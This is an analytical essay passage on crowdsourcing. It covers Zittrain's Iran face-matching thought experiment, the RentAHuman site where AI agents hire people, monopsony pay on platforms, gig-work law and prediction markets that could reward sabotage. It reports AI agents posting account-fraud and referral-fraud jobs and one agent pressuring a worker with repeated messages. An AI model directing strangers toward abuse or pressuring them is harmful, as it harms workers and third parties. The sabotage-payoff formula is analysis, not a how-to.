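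Zittrain's best-known example is hypothetical. In 2009, large crowds in Iran protested against the result of the June election. Zittrain imagined that the government had photographs of the protesters and wanted their names. It also had the photographs from the country's identity cards, but no police force could compare every protester with everyone in the country. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, could do it if the work were split into small tasks. *The sinister powers of crowdsourcing* (Campbell, 2009) describes how each task would show a worker a photograph of a protest, or a face taken from one, beside five randomly chosen identity-card photographs. The worker would say whether any of them matched and earn a few cents.

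A worker in India or the United States could do this over lunch as a sort of puzzle. Zittrain thought the government might even turn it into an addictive game. The task would not mention Iran, so a worker who would never knowingly inform on a protester might identify several in an afternoon.

In his own article, Zittrain gives the same price that others have quoted from his talks, 17,000 dollars per protester, based on Mechanical Turk's rates at the time and 72 million citizens to search. He doesn't show how he calculated it, and the assumptions that Campbell reports lead to a higher figure. With five identity photographs per task and one cent per task, a full search takes 14.4 million tasks and costs 144,000 dollars. *Humans Minds For Sale* (2009), a blog post by someone who heard one of the talks, describes workers comparing a single pair of photographs for two cents, which would bring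 the cost of a full search to 1.44 million dollars. To get down to 17,000 dollars at a cent per task, each task would need about 42 identity photographs, or eight or nine protesters in the same picture. Zittrain may have assumed something like that. His estimate is best taken as a rough guess, and the true cost could easily have been ten times higher. A government could still have afforded that for a few leaders, but hardly for everyone in a large crowd.

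The estimate also ignores mistakes. If workers wrongly saw a match once in every thousand comparisons, a full search would produce 72,000 false matches for each protester. Having other workers check those matches would be cheap and would remove most of them, but people who really look like the protester would remain, and some of them might go to prison.

Governments and police forces were already openly paying people to identify others. Campbell mentions an Iranian website that offered rewards for naming people in photographs of the protests. Stanford FSI's *Jonathan Zittrain on minds for sale*, a summary of a later talk, says police at the University of Colorado offered 50 dollars for the names of students photographed smoking marijuana. The people who answered these offers knew what they were doing. That weakens the example a little, because a government may find enough willing informers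 without hiding the purpose, and hiding it mainly adds people who would have refused.

Another objection is that people worked for hidden purposes long before the internet. Zittrain had also warned that chemists might each solve part of a problem without seeing that the parts made a weapon. Kelman (2010), in *The dark side of crowdsourcing?*, rightly replied that this could happen without crowdsourcing. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to make uranium for the atomic bomb, and most of them did not know it. But keeping them from finding out took a government at war, a fenced town and a large security staff. A platform can keep its workers nearly as ignorant as a side effect of how it divides the work. Its workers do much simpler tasks, though, and nobody has shown that a buyer could run anything like Oak Ridge through a platform.

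Zittrain's main remedy was to make buyers disclose who they are and what the work is for. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing*, thought this would help only partly, because some people need money so badly that they will take a job whatever its purpose. A dishonest buyer can also lie about the purpose. Still, Elisabeth Oppenheimer (2010) reports in *Life in a clickshop* that when she and her fellow researchers asked people on Mechanical Turk, a majority, though not an overwhelming one, liked to know what a project was for. She also describes how a group called the Extraordinaries used the method from the Iranian example to help after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. Volunteers, who all knew the purpose of the work, tried to match photographs of missing people with news pictures from the country.

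Today a government that wanted to do this would hardly need the workers, because face-recognition software can search a database of identity photographs. Zittrain anticipated this in 2008, when he wrote that the harms he described might depend on how many of these tasks computers could take over. Full automation removes any chance that a deceived worker will guess the purpose and stop.

### Paid abuse before AI agents

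In the years after Zittrain's warning, researchers measured how much online work was harmful. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) summarises the main results. Motoyama and colleagues found in 2011 that about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse of web services, such as creating fake accounts. In 2013, Thomas and colleagues traced between 10 and 20 per cent of Twitter accounts later flagged as spam to a few underground merchants, who had earned between 127,000 and 459,000 dollars in ten months. Other services paid people to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out, for as little as a dollar per thousand puzzles.

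So malicious crowdwork was common and very cheap long before AI agents could hire anyone. Buyers mostly wanted fake accounts, fake reviews and spam, which earn a little money each time and don't need much skill. These studies support the claim that buyers can direct strangers towards bad ends, but they provide very little evidence about whether a buyer could direct them towards something large.

### RentAHuman

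The newest version of the idea is RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for errands that software can't run. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent posts a job or picks someone from the list, and the platform holds the payment until the work is finished. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that one early agent offered 100 dollars to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick. Its founder has larger plans. His profile on *RentAHuman*, a page published by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs him, describes AI agents directing labour around the world.

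Mehta and Deshkumar, two independent researchers, copied all 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February 2026. Some offers had room for hundreds of workers, so there were 12,049 places in total. Each separately labelled every offer as a possible security problem or not, and they agreed in most cases. They sorted the problems into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Offers | Median price per worker |
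|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 |
| Impersonating someone at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts | 12 | $10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 |
| Getting round login security | 1 | $60 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 |

As the table shows, most of the abuse cost less than the median of 25 dollars per worker given in the paper's abstract. The abstract presents that figure as the price for these kinds of abuse, but it is the median for all offers on the site, including harmless ones and excluding two jokes priced at about a million dollars each.

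"Abuse" is also too strong a word for some of these offers. The largest class, reconnaissance, includes a request to photograph a glacier and several requests to telephone a public library and confirm its opening hours. The researchers also marked as a security problem an offer to meet someone at a door in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. They stressed that an agent had set the place, time, person and item with no apparent human review. Someone could use the same arrangement for a worse purpose, but that isn't evidence that anyone did. Counting all 35 labels, about 12 per cent of the offers were abusive, well below the 30 per cent that Motoyama and colleagues found on Freelancer.com. The definitions differ, so the gap may not mean much, but these figures provide no evidence that agents made the mix of jobs worse.

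Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple screening would have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules that looked for signs such as certain keywords, or a very low price combined with a very large number of places. The rules flagged 52 offers, of which the researchers count 51 as abuse and one as a mistake. But their six classes add up to only 35 offers, and they do not explain the difference. If 35 is the right number, at least 17 of the 52 flags were wrong, or about one in three. The researchers also wrote the rules after labelling the offers, tested them on the same offers, and did not count a flag on an obvious test or spam posting as a mistake. The rules would probably do worse on new offers, and worse still against posters who knew about them. Even so, the rules flagged only about one offer in six, and a platform that checked those by hand would have found most of the abuse the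 researchers found. They saw no sign that the site was checking any offers.

### What a programmatic channel proves

Of the 303 offers, 204 came through the ordinary website. The other 99 came through what Mehta and Deshkumar call programmatic channels, meaning that a program submitted the offer without anyone filling in the web form. Of those 99, 52 came through an ordinary programming interface and 47 through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

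The evidence doesn't show that AI agents posted a third of the jobs on their own initiative. As Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge, a person can write a short script that posts twenty offers, or can tell an AI assistant exactly what to post and approve each one. They may also have undercounted automated posts, since a program that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary visitor. The figure of 99 is therefore a minimum for automated posts, but AI agents may have posted none of them on their own initiative.

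The researchers found further signs of automation. One account posted 20 offers with a typical gap of 28 seconds between them. Among programmatic offers, 42 per cent followed the previous one within a minute, compared with 17 per cent on the website. Some offers told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that a human would probably have caught. This is good evidence that software was working with little supervision, but it doesn't show who decided what the software was for. The clearest abuse that the researchers describe came from people using the platform as a tool, and the researchers could not rule out a human behind any of the offers that looked like an agent's own idea. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) likewise notes that an agent on the site is usually working for a company or a developer.

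Workers could not tell which offers had been posted programmatically. The platform could see how each offer had arrived, but its field for the type of poster read "human" for 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 programmatic ones.

### How much work got done

JURIST reported in July 2026 that more than 776,000 people had signed up, by the platform's own count, but there was far less work than that suggests. In its first days, the site claimed 81,000 workers and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand workers per agent, according to The News International's *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, posters had filled 0.8 per cent or about 2.4 per cent of the places, depending on which of the paper's counts is used. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had never officially had a worker.

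Reece Rogers of WIRED offered himself for hire on the site for two days and earned nothing, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. One agent offered him 110 dollars to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic for a start-up, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Futurism's *Boss Moves* reviewed his account and concluded that the site did more to advertise AI agents than to supply them with labour. Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks* found jobs that had attracted several applicants but that no one had finished, and suggested that people were often setting up or testing the tasks.

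RentAHuman is therefore weak evidence that machines already direct many strangers. It is better evidence that many people are willing to take such work. The typical offer drew 29 applications, and one drew 7,815. Even offers that both researchers had marked as account fraud drew dozens. The platform was short of agents with tasks to assign and money to pay for them, and that could change quickly.

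### Is "intelligence" the right word?

A system that organises strangers might still not be very intelligent. Calling it intelligent implies that it does more than organise, so one question is whether people and machines together do better than the best person or machine alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). It did better than people alone, so the AI was helping them, but adding people often made the results worse than the AI's own.

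The results depended on the task and on who was better at it. Combining people and AI made results worse when the task was to make a decision. Results were significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text. Adding the AI helped when people were better than the AI alone, but adding people hurt when the AI was better. One likely reason is that a person who is worse than the machine is also bad at telling when to overrule it. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems in them were far weaker than today's. As AI improves, adding people will make results worse on more tasks, unless designers find better ways to divide the work.

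That result gives little support for the word "intelligence", at least if it means giving better answers. But most of these experiments paired one person with one system on one task, while the charity needed many simple judgments for its map. Any careful person could judge a shop entrance, but no single person could judge 4,000 of them in a week. The platform got them all done and caught some of the mistakes. Much of what human-machine systems add is of this kind, and "capacity" might be a better word for it. Capacity also helps a buyer with bad intentions if his project consists of many easy pieces, but not if it depends on a difficult piece that none of the workers can do.

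A later experiment suggests that AI may reduce the number of people a buyer needs. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, gave 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble real product development problems to work on alone or in pairs, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Using AI in place of a second person saves wages, but it also means that someone with a purpose to hide has one less colleague who needs to know about it.

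## How buyers can underpay and control workers

A buyer who organises strangers through a platform usually also sets their pay, on terms they cannot negotiate. Low pay doesn't by itself show that the buyer exploits them. In a 2011 review of Zittrain's work for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Frank Pasquale roughly divided up the price of a 30-cent banana. The retailer gets 13 cents, the importer 7, the plantation owner 5, the shipper 4, and the worker who picked it 1. Many people would say something is wrong with the worker's share, but they would disagree about what is wrong, and so about which further facts they need to judge it.

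### Three accounts of exploitation

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and theories differ on what makes the advantage unfair. Karl Marx's account in *Capital* (1867) is based on working hours. Suppose the picker works eight hours and produces enough in the first five to cover her wage. Marx called the other three hours surplus labour, which the employer gets for nothing, and he measured exploitation by the ratio of those three hours to the first five, which is 60 per cent. On this account, nearly every employer who profits from hired labour exploits people, including a kind one in a competitive market. A platform's profits are therefore enough to show that it exploits workers, and good platforms differ from bad ones only in degree. Marx assumed that labour alone creates value, which most economists reject.

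Many economists instead follow Arthur Pigou, who compared a worker's pay with her marginal product, which is what her employer would lose if she worked one hour less. If her last hour brings in 20 dollars and she gets 12, he underpays her by 8. An employer's profit or loss doesn't show whether he underpays by this measure. Calculating the gap directly requires knowing what the work is worth to the employer, which he rarely publishes, but one can also estimate the gap from how easily his workers could leave.

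In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer examined how a deal can be unfair even when both sides want it. For example, a tow truck driver asks a motorist stuck in the snow for 1,000 dollars for a job that normally costs 100. The motorist agrees and is better off than if nobody had come, but the driver has taken unfair advantage of him. Wertheimer tentatively suggested comparing the price with the one in a competitive market, where neither side could profit from the other's particular difficulty. A buyer can therefore take unfair advantage of a worker even if she agrees to the deal and gains from it. The relevant evidence is what buyers pay for similar work when workers can go elsewhere.

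The same job can be exploitative under one of these accounts and not under another. In a market with many buyers, a woman in a very poor country who labels photographs for a dollar an hour may be paid the full value her work adds. Marx would still count her as exploited if the buyer makes a profit, but under the other two accounts she would be poor without being exploited.

### How much a buyer can underpay

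Monopsony power, which a buyer has when workers cannot easily leave, has a simple formula. Suppose a buyer gets 100 hours of work a day and pays everyone the same hourly wage, *w*. If he raises the wage by 1 per cent, the original 100 hours cost him *w* more in total. The raise also attracts *e* extra hours, where *e* is the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage by which the hours on offer rise when the wage rises by 1 per cent. Each extra hour brings in the marginal revenue product (MRP), the revenue that the last hour adds, so he gains MRP − *w* on it.

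A buyer who wants the largest profit raises the wage until the cost of another rise equals the gain:

*w* = *e* × (MRP − *w*), which gives *w* = MRP × *e* / (1 + *e*).

If *e* is 4, the wage is 80 per cent of MRP, or 16 dollars an hour for work worth 20 dollars. Raising it by 1 per cent would cost the employer 16 dollars for every 100 hours he already buys. It would also bring in four more hours at a profit of about 4 dollars each, so he would gain nothing by paying more. If *e* is 0.1, the wage is only about 9 per cent of MRP, or 1.82 dollars an hour. Workers barely respond to pay in this case, so a raise would mostly go to people who would have worked for him anyway.

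The elasticity in the formula, *e*, is the one a single buyer faces. In a perfectly competitive market, a buyer who cut pay slightly would lose all his workers to other buyers, so *e* would be enormous and the wage would be close to MRP.

### The experiments on Mechanical Turk

Online platforms should be nearly that competitive. The economist Peter Kuhn suggested in 2004 that information technology would weaken employers' power over pay by making it easier to search for jobs. On Mechanical Turk, a worker can see thousands of tasks and switch freely between buyers. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measured how strongly the platform's workers respond to pay.

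The researchers measured how long it took to fill about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. Comparing pay with filling time directly would be misleading, because a dull or difficult task may pay more and still fill slowly. So they used machine learning to predict each batch's pay and filling time from its wording, size, time limit and other features, then tested whether batches that paid more than predicted also filled faster than predicted. A batch that paid 1 per cent more than predicted filled about 0.08 per cent faster. At that rate, doubling the pay would shorten the wait by roughly 6 per cent.

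Because the predictions may have missed something important about the tasks, Dube and colleagues also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had varied pay at random. In three of these, the researchers posted a small task, asked workers whether they wanted to hear about future work, and then offered random groups the same new task at different rates of pay. No group could see what the others were offered. In the other two, people who had finished a task could do more of the same for a randomly chosen bonus.

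| Task | Pay on offer | People | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting differences | 50 cents or $1.50 to start | 600 | 0.05 |
| Judging whether a product review is positive | 3, 4 or 5 cents to start | 1,800 | 0.07 |
| Thinking of uses for a brick | 0, 5 or 25 cents to start | 338 | 0.12 |
| Transcribing paragraphs | 10 to 25 cents to continue | 328 | 0.23 |
| Marking old census pages | 5 to 15 cents to continue | 5,184 | 0.05 |

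All five estimates are very low, although several are too imprecise to rule out zero. In the brick experiment, 52 per cent accepted the task for no pay, and 69 per cent accepted it for 25 cents. Hobbyists do not fully explain the results, because in the census experiment even people who worked on the site for more than ten hours and mainly for the money had an elasticity of only about 0.12.

A buyer has to attract workers and then keep them, so the model that Dube and colleagues use adds the elasticities of recruitment and retention. The three recruitment experiments together give 0.06, and the two retention experiments average about 0.14. The sum, *e*, is 0.2, which makes the wage 17 per cent of MRP. Dube and colleagues conclude that workers would get less than 20 per cent of what their work adds, but the figure is sensitive to the choice of retention experiment. It would be 23 per cent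 with the transcription result alone and 10 per cent with the census result alone.

Buyers have a lot of power even though there are many of them. Dube and colleagues think this is partly because workers' tastes differ (some like transcribing and others can't stand it) and partly because workers cannot sort tasks by hourly pay. The site shows what a task pays but not how long it really takes or whether the buyer is likely to approve the work. Amazon could improve this, but it may have little reason to if buyers are quicker than workers to leave for another platform.

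### Having the power and using it

A buyer would pay 17 per cent of a task's worth if he knew the elasticity and cared only about profit. The experiments did not measure what the tasks were worth to buyers, so they did not measure the actual gap between worth and pay. A buyer may also pay more because he thinks it fair, wants careful work, or picks a number that looks reasonable. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019) found in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* that wages cluster at round numbers, including in online labour markets, and that employers' mistakes explain this better than workers' preference for such numbers.

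When elasticity is low, a buyer also loses little by overpaying. In the simple model with *e* at 0.1, a buyer who pays twice the most profitable wage loses less than 4 per cent of his profit. With *e* at 4, he would lose about a fifth of his profit by paying one eighth more than the most profitable wage. So the experiments are good evidence that buyers on Mechanical Turk could pay very little, and also that they could afford to pay much more. Some have chosen to pay more. Dube and colleagues mention that the Russell Sage Foundation, which funds social science, set a minimum wage for crowdwork.

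The experiments also cover only one task at a time, over a short period. A buyer who underpays for months may get a reputation for it, and workers may then avoid him, but none of these experiments could detect that.

### What platform workers earn

Irani and Silberman wrote in *Turkopticon* (2013) that experienced workers on Mechanical Turk often made a few dollars an hour, though that was before large language models could do many of the same tasks. More recently, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, published in March 2026 by French public research institutes and the charity Médecins du Monde. The couriers worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than 4 euros an hour after expenses, or about 250 euros a week. France's minimum wage is roughly 12 euros an hour before deductions.

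Unpaid waiting is one reason earnings are so low. Workers in the United States and a dozen other countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their hours waiting for orders. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, puts the unpaid share at up to 40 per cent where platforms pay only for "engaged time". An app that pays 15 euros for each hour of actual delivery can truthfully advertise that rate, but a courier who spends 40 per cent of her time waiting makes only 9 euros per hour of work. If her bicycle and phone cost her 3 euros an hour, she keeps 6.

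Human Rights Watch is campaigning for stricter rules, and some of its evidence supports less than it seems to. For example, it notes that only one of seven large platforms in Germany could show the research project Fairwork that its workers earn the minimum wage after expenses. The other six may pay less, or they may pay enough but not have had the records to prove it.

Whether the French couriers are exploited depends on how exploitation is defined. If the companies make a profit, they easily meet Marx's test. An economist would also want to know how much an extra hour of delivery adds to a company's revenue, since pay can be low because customers won't pay much for delivery. We also can't assume that people who label data for AI companies earn about as much as couriers. They don't need a bicycle, but a worker in Bordeaux may be competing with one in Nairobi to label the same photograph.

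### Pay set by algorithm

During the years Dube and colleagues studied, buyers on Mechanical Turk generally had to offer every worker the same price. This limited their monopsony power, because they could not attract another worker without also paying the others more. An app that makes a separate offer to each worker can remove this limit.

Suppose three drivers would accept a ride for 6, 9 and 14 dollars, and each ride is worth 16 dollars to the company. If the company must offer everyone the same price, it does best by offering 9 dollars. Two drivers accept, the company makes 14 dollars, and the driver who would have accepted 6 gets 3 dollars more than their minimum. Now suppose the software has learned from past refusals what each driver will accept. It offers 6, 9 and 14 dollars, all three accept, and the company makes 19. Average pay has risen from 9 dollars to about 9.67, and one more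 passenger gets a ride, but no driver gets more than their minimum. Anyone who looked only at average pay would think the drivers were doing better.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to assign tasks, set pay and dismiss people. This establishes that software sets the pay, but not that it finds the lowest pay each driver will accept. Showing that would require records of what the company offered each driver and who refused. Comparing drivers who received different offers for similar rides at the same time would also help.

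### Monitoring and the cost of saying no

The data for such offers come from monitoring. Zittrain warned in 2009 that online workers might have to accept that someone was watching every mouse click. That was common by late 2026, if a figure from the EU agency Eurofound is right. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) relayed Eurofound's finding that more than 40 per cent of platform workers reported invasive monitoring, little autonomy, and features that turn work into a game. The figure is based on workers' own reports, and people may disagree about what counts as invasive.

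Monitoring also helps a platform reward and punish workers. Some workers told Human Rights Watch that ratings and bonuses pushed them to accept unsafe orders. Human Rights Watch also cites a 2026 study by the Technical University of Dresden, which found that delivery riders in Germany had nearly one traffic accident a year on average, and about five in their first year. Pressure from the app could explain the higher first-year rate, but so could inexperience. On Mechanical Turk, buyers can reject finished work, and each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating. If the rating falls too far, the site hides tasks that require a higher one.

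This kind of control also affects people outside the deal. In the earlier example of a trade that harmed outsiders, a worker who learned about the harm wanted at least 45 for a job worth 40 to the buyer, so there was no deal. If refusing would also cost her 10 in lost future work, she would accept 35 and the trade would go ahead, even though she objects to the harm as much as before. The effect is probably weak on a site where workers can skip any task without penalty, and stronger where an app counts refusals against them.

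### When the buyer no longer needs the worker

The discussion so far has assumed that the buyer needs a person to do the job. If a program can judge a product review for a tenth of a cent, he won't pay a person more than that unless she does it better. MRP in the formula falls, because the worker's last hour now adds only what the program would cost for the same work. She could then be paid her full MRP and still not earn enough to live on. By the economists' measure she would no longer be exploited, but she would be poorer than when the buyer kept four fifths of a larger amount.

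She would also lose the ability to threaten to stop working. Irani and Silberman observed that Mechanical Turk had so many interchangeable workers that it could easily lose those who disliked its terms. Zittrain similarly described how a company facing a strict new law in New York could disconnect its contractors there and send the work to Arizona. But workers in Arizona can organise too, or get their state to pass the same law. A program can't do either, so a buyer who can switch to one has much less reason to bargain.

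Some workers will gain instead. A translator who corrects a machine's draft may finish three times as many pages, so each hour of her work may produce more value. But she will earn more only if buyers have to compete for her. If customers don't want three times as much translation, fewer translators will have work, and those who remain will know that others are waiting to replace them.

### Flexibility and better offers

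Many people like this kind of work. Zittrain pointed out that online contracting gives people who work from home far more choice than commuting to a single employer would. Irani and Silberman admit they began with a strong bias against Mechanical Turk, but they found that for every worker who needed the money for rent or groceries, another was doing tasks for fun or to kill time. Someone who would otherwise be watching television may reasonably accept 2 dollars an hour. But the argument from flexibility is much weaker for a courier who works 63 hours a week. A minimum hourly wage doesn't require fixed hours, though a platform that had to pay for waiting time might limit how many people could log on at once.

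Defenders of platforms also say that platforms reach people who have no better offer. Zittrain mentioned a programme that sent online tasks to refugees in Kenya, who would presumably have been worse off without it. This is a good argument against banning such work. It also raises a puzzle that Wertheimer took seriously: if a buyer may decline to hire the refugees at all, how can it be worse to hire them on poor terms they prefer to nothing?

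A government could improve the terms of the work without banning it, for example by setting a minimum wage. With a minimum of 10 dollars an hour, the buyer who pays 1.82 dollars for an hour of work worth 20 would still make a profit of 10 dollars, so he would go on hiring, and more people would want to work for him. A minimum wage can therefore raise pay without reducing employment when buyers have monopsony power. But this minimum would end any job worth less than 10 dollars an hour to the buyer, and it would give him a stronger reason to use a machine. The defenders would be right to worry if the refugees' tasks were worth very little.

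### Turkopticon and the use of records

A platform records when a worker started, what she submitted and who rejected it, whereas a foreman who cheats a worker out of an hour's pay may leave no trace. The platform's records could make abuse easier to prove, but the platform holds them and each worker sees only her own part.

Irani and Silberman built Turkopticon to get round this. They had asked workers on Mechanical Turk what should be in a workers' bill of rights. Of the 67 who answered, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections. Amazon's terms gave buyers all rights to the work even if they refused to pay, so they could reject it and use it anyway. Faster payment was requested by 26 workers, since Amazon allowed buyers 30 days to evaluate and pay for work. Only 7 explicitly mentioned a minimum wage or payment, although 14 asked for fair pay more generally.

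Turkopticon is a browser extension that lets workers review buyers and read one another's reviews while choosing tasks. By 2013, in its fourth year, people had installed it more than 7,000 times. It gives workers recourse that buyers had little reason to offer. One buyer, Dahn Tamir, said that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. The head of a crowdsourcing start-up said that many complaints might lead his team to change its software, but that the team rarely reversed old decisions.

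If enough workers avoid bad buyers, the elasticity those buyers face goes up and underpaying becomes less profitable. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale. Turkopticon had been running for years when Dube and colleagues collected their data, and they still found that workers responded very weakly to pay. Turkopticon may have helped more against buyers who refused to pay at all. But a bad review cannot force a buyer to pay, so workers usually need the law for that.

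### The law in December 2026

Courts dealt with a similar problem long before the internet. Irani and Silberman describe a 1985 American case, *Donovan v. DialAmerica*, in which a company treated people who looked up telephone numbers at home as independent contractors. The court decided that they were employees entitled to the minimum wage. The main legal question about platforms is still whether a worker is really self-employed.

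The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. Employees can then claim the minimum wage and sick pay under national law. The European Commission estimates that about one in five of the EU's roughly 43 million platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed, according to Human Rights Watch. The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how automated systems monitor and evaluate people. Platforms may not track workers off duty or try to predict who will join a union. An earlier draft listed specific signs of control. The final text leaves member states to define them, according to *A window of opportunity at risk* in Internet Policy Review, so a courier may find it easier to prove she is an employee in one country than in another.

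Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. The Commission can now take the others to court, and the court may fine them. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told reporters that the delay was not especially surprising. According to Europinione, she is also concerned that the Czech government might use the new law to weaken protections in other sectors.

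The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. The National Law Review reports that the governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it and those of the United Kingdom and India abstained. The convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it cannot bind any country before June 2027.

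The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers self-employed workers as well as employees. De Stefano (2026), who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, considers this central to the convention's importance in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. The convention requires countries to guarantee any applicable minimum wage to employees, but only to consider doing so for the self-employed. Platforms must pay what they owe on time and in full, but this may not help a worker whose contract lets the buyer reject her work and owe her nothing. She can ask for a written explanation of an important automated decision against her, and for a review if the decision withholds money due to her or closes her account.

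The convention also gives workers a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe puts their own life or health in serious and immediate danger. It gives no such right to a worker who fears the job will harm somebody else. A courier could refuse to ride through a storm, but this right would not protect her if she refused to deliver a parcel she suspected was meant to hurt the recipient.

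## How rewards and wealth become concentrated

Couriers and crowdworkers earn money by doing tasks that somebody has ordered. A market can also pay people when an event happens, even if nobody ordered it. If thousands of people each bet a few dollars on whether a bridge will open on time, together they may create a large reward for whoever can delay it, though none of them meant to offer one.

A system can concentrate incentives by pooling many people's bets into a large prize, or by letting wealth collect in few hands, so that a small number of people can buy what they want without anyone else's agreement. Either can happen without the other, since the people betting may all have modest means, and a billionaire can get rich without anyone placing a bet.

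### How a bet can reward sabotage

Prices in a prediction market work as estimates because traders buy whatever looks too cheap. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a company delays its new phone, and the contract sells for 2 cents. A trader who puts the chance of a delay at 5 per cent expects each contract to bring in 5 cents on average, so she buys. Purchases like hers push the price up until nobody thinks the contract is a bargain. If the price stays at 2 cents, traders as a group think the chance is about 2 per cent.

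Suppose one trader buys 100,000 of these contracts for 2,000 dollars. If the phone comes out on time, he loses his 2,000 dollars. If it is late, he collects 100,000 dollars, a gain of 98,000. That gain comes from the sellers, who might be 1,000 people who each sold 100 contracts, taking 2 dollars and risking a loss of 98. Each of them is betting that the phone will be on time, but together they have put up the 98,000 dollars he gains if it is late.

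Most traders can do nothing about the launch. But perhaps this one is an engineer at the company who could plant a fault in the software and so raise the chance of a delay from 2 to 90 per cent. His average payout would rise from 2,000 dollars to 90,000, so the sabotage is worth 88,000 dollars to him before costs. Suppose getting caught would cost him 200,000 dollars in lost pay, fines and legal fees. If the chance of that is one in two, the average cost is 100,000 dollars and sabotage doesn't pay. If it is one in ten, the average cost is 20,000 dollars and sabotage pays well. More generally, causing an event pays when

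*n* × (*q* − *p*) > *c* + *d* × *F*

where *n* is the number of one-dollar contracts he holds, *p* and *q* are the chances of the event without and with his interference, *c* is what the interference costs him, *d* is the chance of detection, and *F* is what he loses if someone detects him.

A delay might cost the company 10 million dollars, but the formula leaves out this loss because it is an externality of the bet. The people who sold the contracts would also like to prevent a delay, but each stands to lose only 98 dollars, which is too little to make anyone investigate.

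### Thin trading and moving prices

The engineer's plan assumes that he can buy 100,000 contracts at 2 cents, but usually he can't. *The Market Is the Reward* notes that only the most prominent questions have many traders. A large order soon uses up the cheap offers, and the buyer has to pay more for the rest.

Some markets use an automated dealer that is always willing to trade but raises its price as people buy. The economist Robin Hanson designed the best-known pricing rule for such dealers. A number *b* determines how slowly the price moves. If trading starts at 50 cents, the sponsor who funds the dealer can lose at most *b* × ln 2, or about 0.69 × *b*. From a price of *p*, buying *n* contracts costs

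*b* × ln(1 − *p* + *p* × e^(*n*/*b*))

With *b* at 1,000 dollars, the sponsor risks only 693 dollars. The first contracts cost the engineer 2 cents each, but the price rises as he buys, so 100,000 of them cost 96,088 dollars. A delay would then earn him 3,912 dollars instead of 98,000. He could buy them all for about 2,100 dollars if *b* were a million dollars, but the sponsor would then have to risk 693,000 dollars. A trader can therefore win a large sum only if the sponsor risks a lot or many other traders take the opposite side.

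A large order may also expose him. If the price jumps from 2 cents to 40 with no news, the company may suspect that somebody knows something and check its software. An exchange that has its customers' names can find out who bought.

### The Policy Analysis Market

Hanson also helped to design the market that first made this worry famous. In 2003, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was funding the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would have bet on economic growth, political stability and military activity in the Middle East. The prices were meant to combine information that no single intelligence agency had. But the project's website gave the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of a possible bet. On 28 July, the senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project as a market in terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day,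 before anyone had traded.

Some critics found it repugnant to profit from killings. Others feared that a terrorist could bet on his own attack. Hanson replied that the examples on the website misrepresented the project, and that its stakes would have been too small to pay for an attack. A terrorist who wanted to make money could already bet against airline shares, in a much larger market. Defenders added that a terrorist who bought contracts would raise the price, which would serve as a warning.

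The point about small stakes is a good defence of that project, but not of a market with large stakes. A market too small to tempt a saboteur may also be too small to attract anyone with valuable information. The comparison with shares is stronger. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American investigators examined suspicious trades in airline shares and found no link to the plotters. That is mildly reassuring, although those plotters expected to die and so had less reason to seek a profit.

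### Traders who could influence the event

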